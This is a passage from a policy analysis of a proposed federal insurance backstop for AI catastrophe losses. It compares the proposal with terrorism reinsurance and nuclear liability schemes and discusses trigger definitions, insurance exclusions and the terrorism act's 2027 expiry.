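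However, the other four developers now stand to gain $80 million a year by making it buy the safeguard. They could do so if the scheme let them inspect one another and expel or surcharge careless members. In 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants. AI developers may find mutual inspection harder, because they compete fiercely and guard their methods.

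A backstop can also reduce private cover. Investors would earn less from AI catastrophe bonds if the government offered to take the same risk for free. Allen wants to delay the backstop until a national incident database has produced loss data. This is sensible, because Congress would otherwise have to guess how large the backstop should be. But developers and insurers might postpone their own arrangements if they knew a federal scheme was coming.

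Allen could better defend his position by arguing that companies may already expect the government to rescue them, whether or not it has promised to. Eleven days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, President Bush signed a law giving airlines $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, with no levy on the industry beforehand. If AI developers expect similar treatment, a formal scheme that made them pay the first $20 billion could leave taxpayers with less risk than they have now. The government could also charge developers a yearly fee for its guarantee, as Britain does with Pool Re, though any initial price, including zero, would be a guess.

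### Why the trigger is hard to write

Allen wants the law to specify in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the total losses must be, and which official decides. He cites the litigation over Merck's NotPetya claim as a warning. All three would be hard to define for AI.

If thousands of shopping chatbots revealed customers' details in the same month, the cause might be a defect in the model, a criminal's hidden instruction, or a cloud company's mistake. The developer would want to call it a cyberattack if that kept it from paying, while businesses would prefer whichever explanation got them paid. A court ruling that made ordinary chatbots unlawful could also cause losses across many firms, even if the model had worked properly.

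A total is also hard to calculate when claims arrive slowly. A bomb goes off on a single day, so insurers can estimate the damage within weeks. But if an update in March made a model worse at chemistry, people might get hurt until September and sue over the next four years. With a $5 billion threshold, claims might reach $1 billion in the first year, $3 billion by the second and $6 billion by the fourth. An insurer could go bankrupt before the scheme started to pay.

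The official would also have to decide which losses belong to the same event. Some shops would have used the March update, and others an older version. Some vendors would have added instructions that made the fault worse. As the total approached $5 billion, anyone hoping for public money would have a reason to blame the update for as many injuries as possible.

A trigger that is precise enough to avoid these arguments may exclude losses that people expected it to cover. After the 2017 London Bridge attack, police closed the area around Borough Market for more than a week. Many traders couldn't claim for lost business because their terrorism cover, like Pool Re's reinsurance, required physical damage. Parliament changed the law in 2019 so that Pool Re could cover such losses. An AI scheme that paid only when a major developer's service was down for 24 hours would have a trigger that is easy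 to measure, but it wouldn't cover losses caused by dangerous advice.

Certification can hurt some policyholders. An American business that declines terrorism cover often has a policy that excludes certified acts, so it may be better off if the Treasury secretary doesn't certify an attack. If insurers wrote similar exclusions under a federal AI scheme, an official declaration of an AI catastrophe could remove a shop's cover.

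### A backstop doesn't restore excluded cover

A federal scheme that reimburses insurers helps the hardware shop only if the shop's insurer has to pay a claim. If the shop's policy contains ISO's CG 40 47 exclusion, the insurer owes nothing for an injury arising from generative AI, so the government has nothing to reimburse.

The 2002 terrorism act overrode most existing terrorism exclusions and required insurers to offer terrorism cover. Price-Anderson requires reactor operators to buy insurance. Allen's recommendation includes no similar duty, so insurers could keep their AI exclusions and the government could end up backing very little cover. Insurers might voluntarily drop some exclusions once they no longer feared the largest losses. But they also exclude AI for reasons a backstop wouldn't change, such as not knowing how their customers use it.

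If Congress added a duty to offer AI cover, it would have to choose carefully which types of insurance the duty applied to. The terrorism act leaves out professional liability insurance, which a business would mainly rely on if its AI gave a client bad financial advice. An AI scheme that copied the act's list of insurance types would miss many of the claims it was created for.

### What Congress has to decide by the end of 2027

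The terrorism act is due to expire on 31 December 2027. Congress has renewed it four times but let it lapse for 12 days in January 2015. Businesses will notice the deadline well before it arrives, because any one-year policy that starts after 1 January 2027 will still be running when the act expires. Before earlier deadlines, some insurers added clauses that would remove terrorism cover if Congress failed to renew the act.

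According to CSIS, the act already covers cyberattacks that the Treasury secretary certifies as terrorism, and Pool Re has covered physical damage from cyberterrorism since 2018. Either scheme could therefore cover a terrorist's use of AI to wreck a power station, but neither could cover a faulty model update, because nobody intended to coerce the public or influence a government.

Congress could add AI failures when it renews the act, which would be quicker than creating a separate scheme. But Congress would then probably copy the terrorism model, under which ordinary insurers and policyholders pay instead of developers. To make developers pay first, it would have to write new rules on who contributes and how much.

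Allen identifies no federal bill that would create such a backstop, and he mentions none in his long description of the draft Great American AI Act. The next Congress could at least use the hearings on renewing the terrorism act to ask developers how much of a $30 billion loss they could pay on their own.
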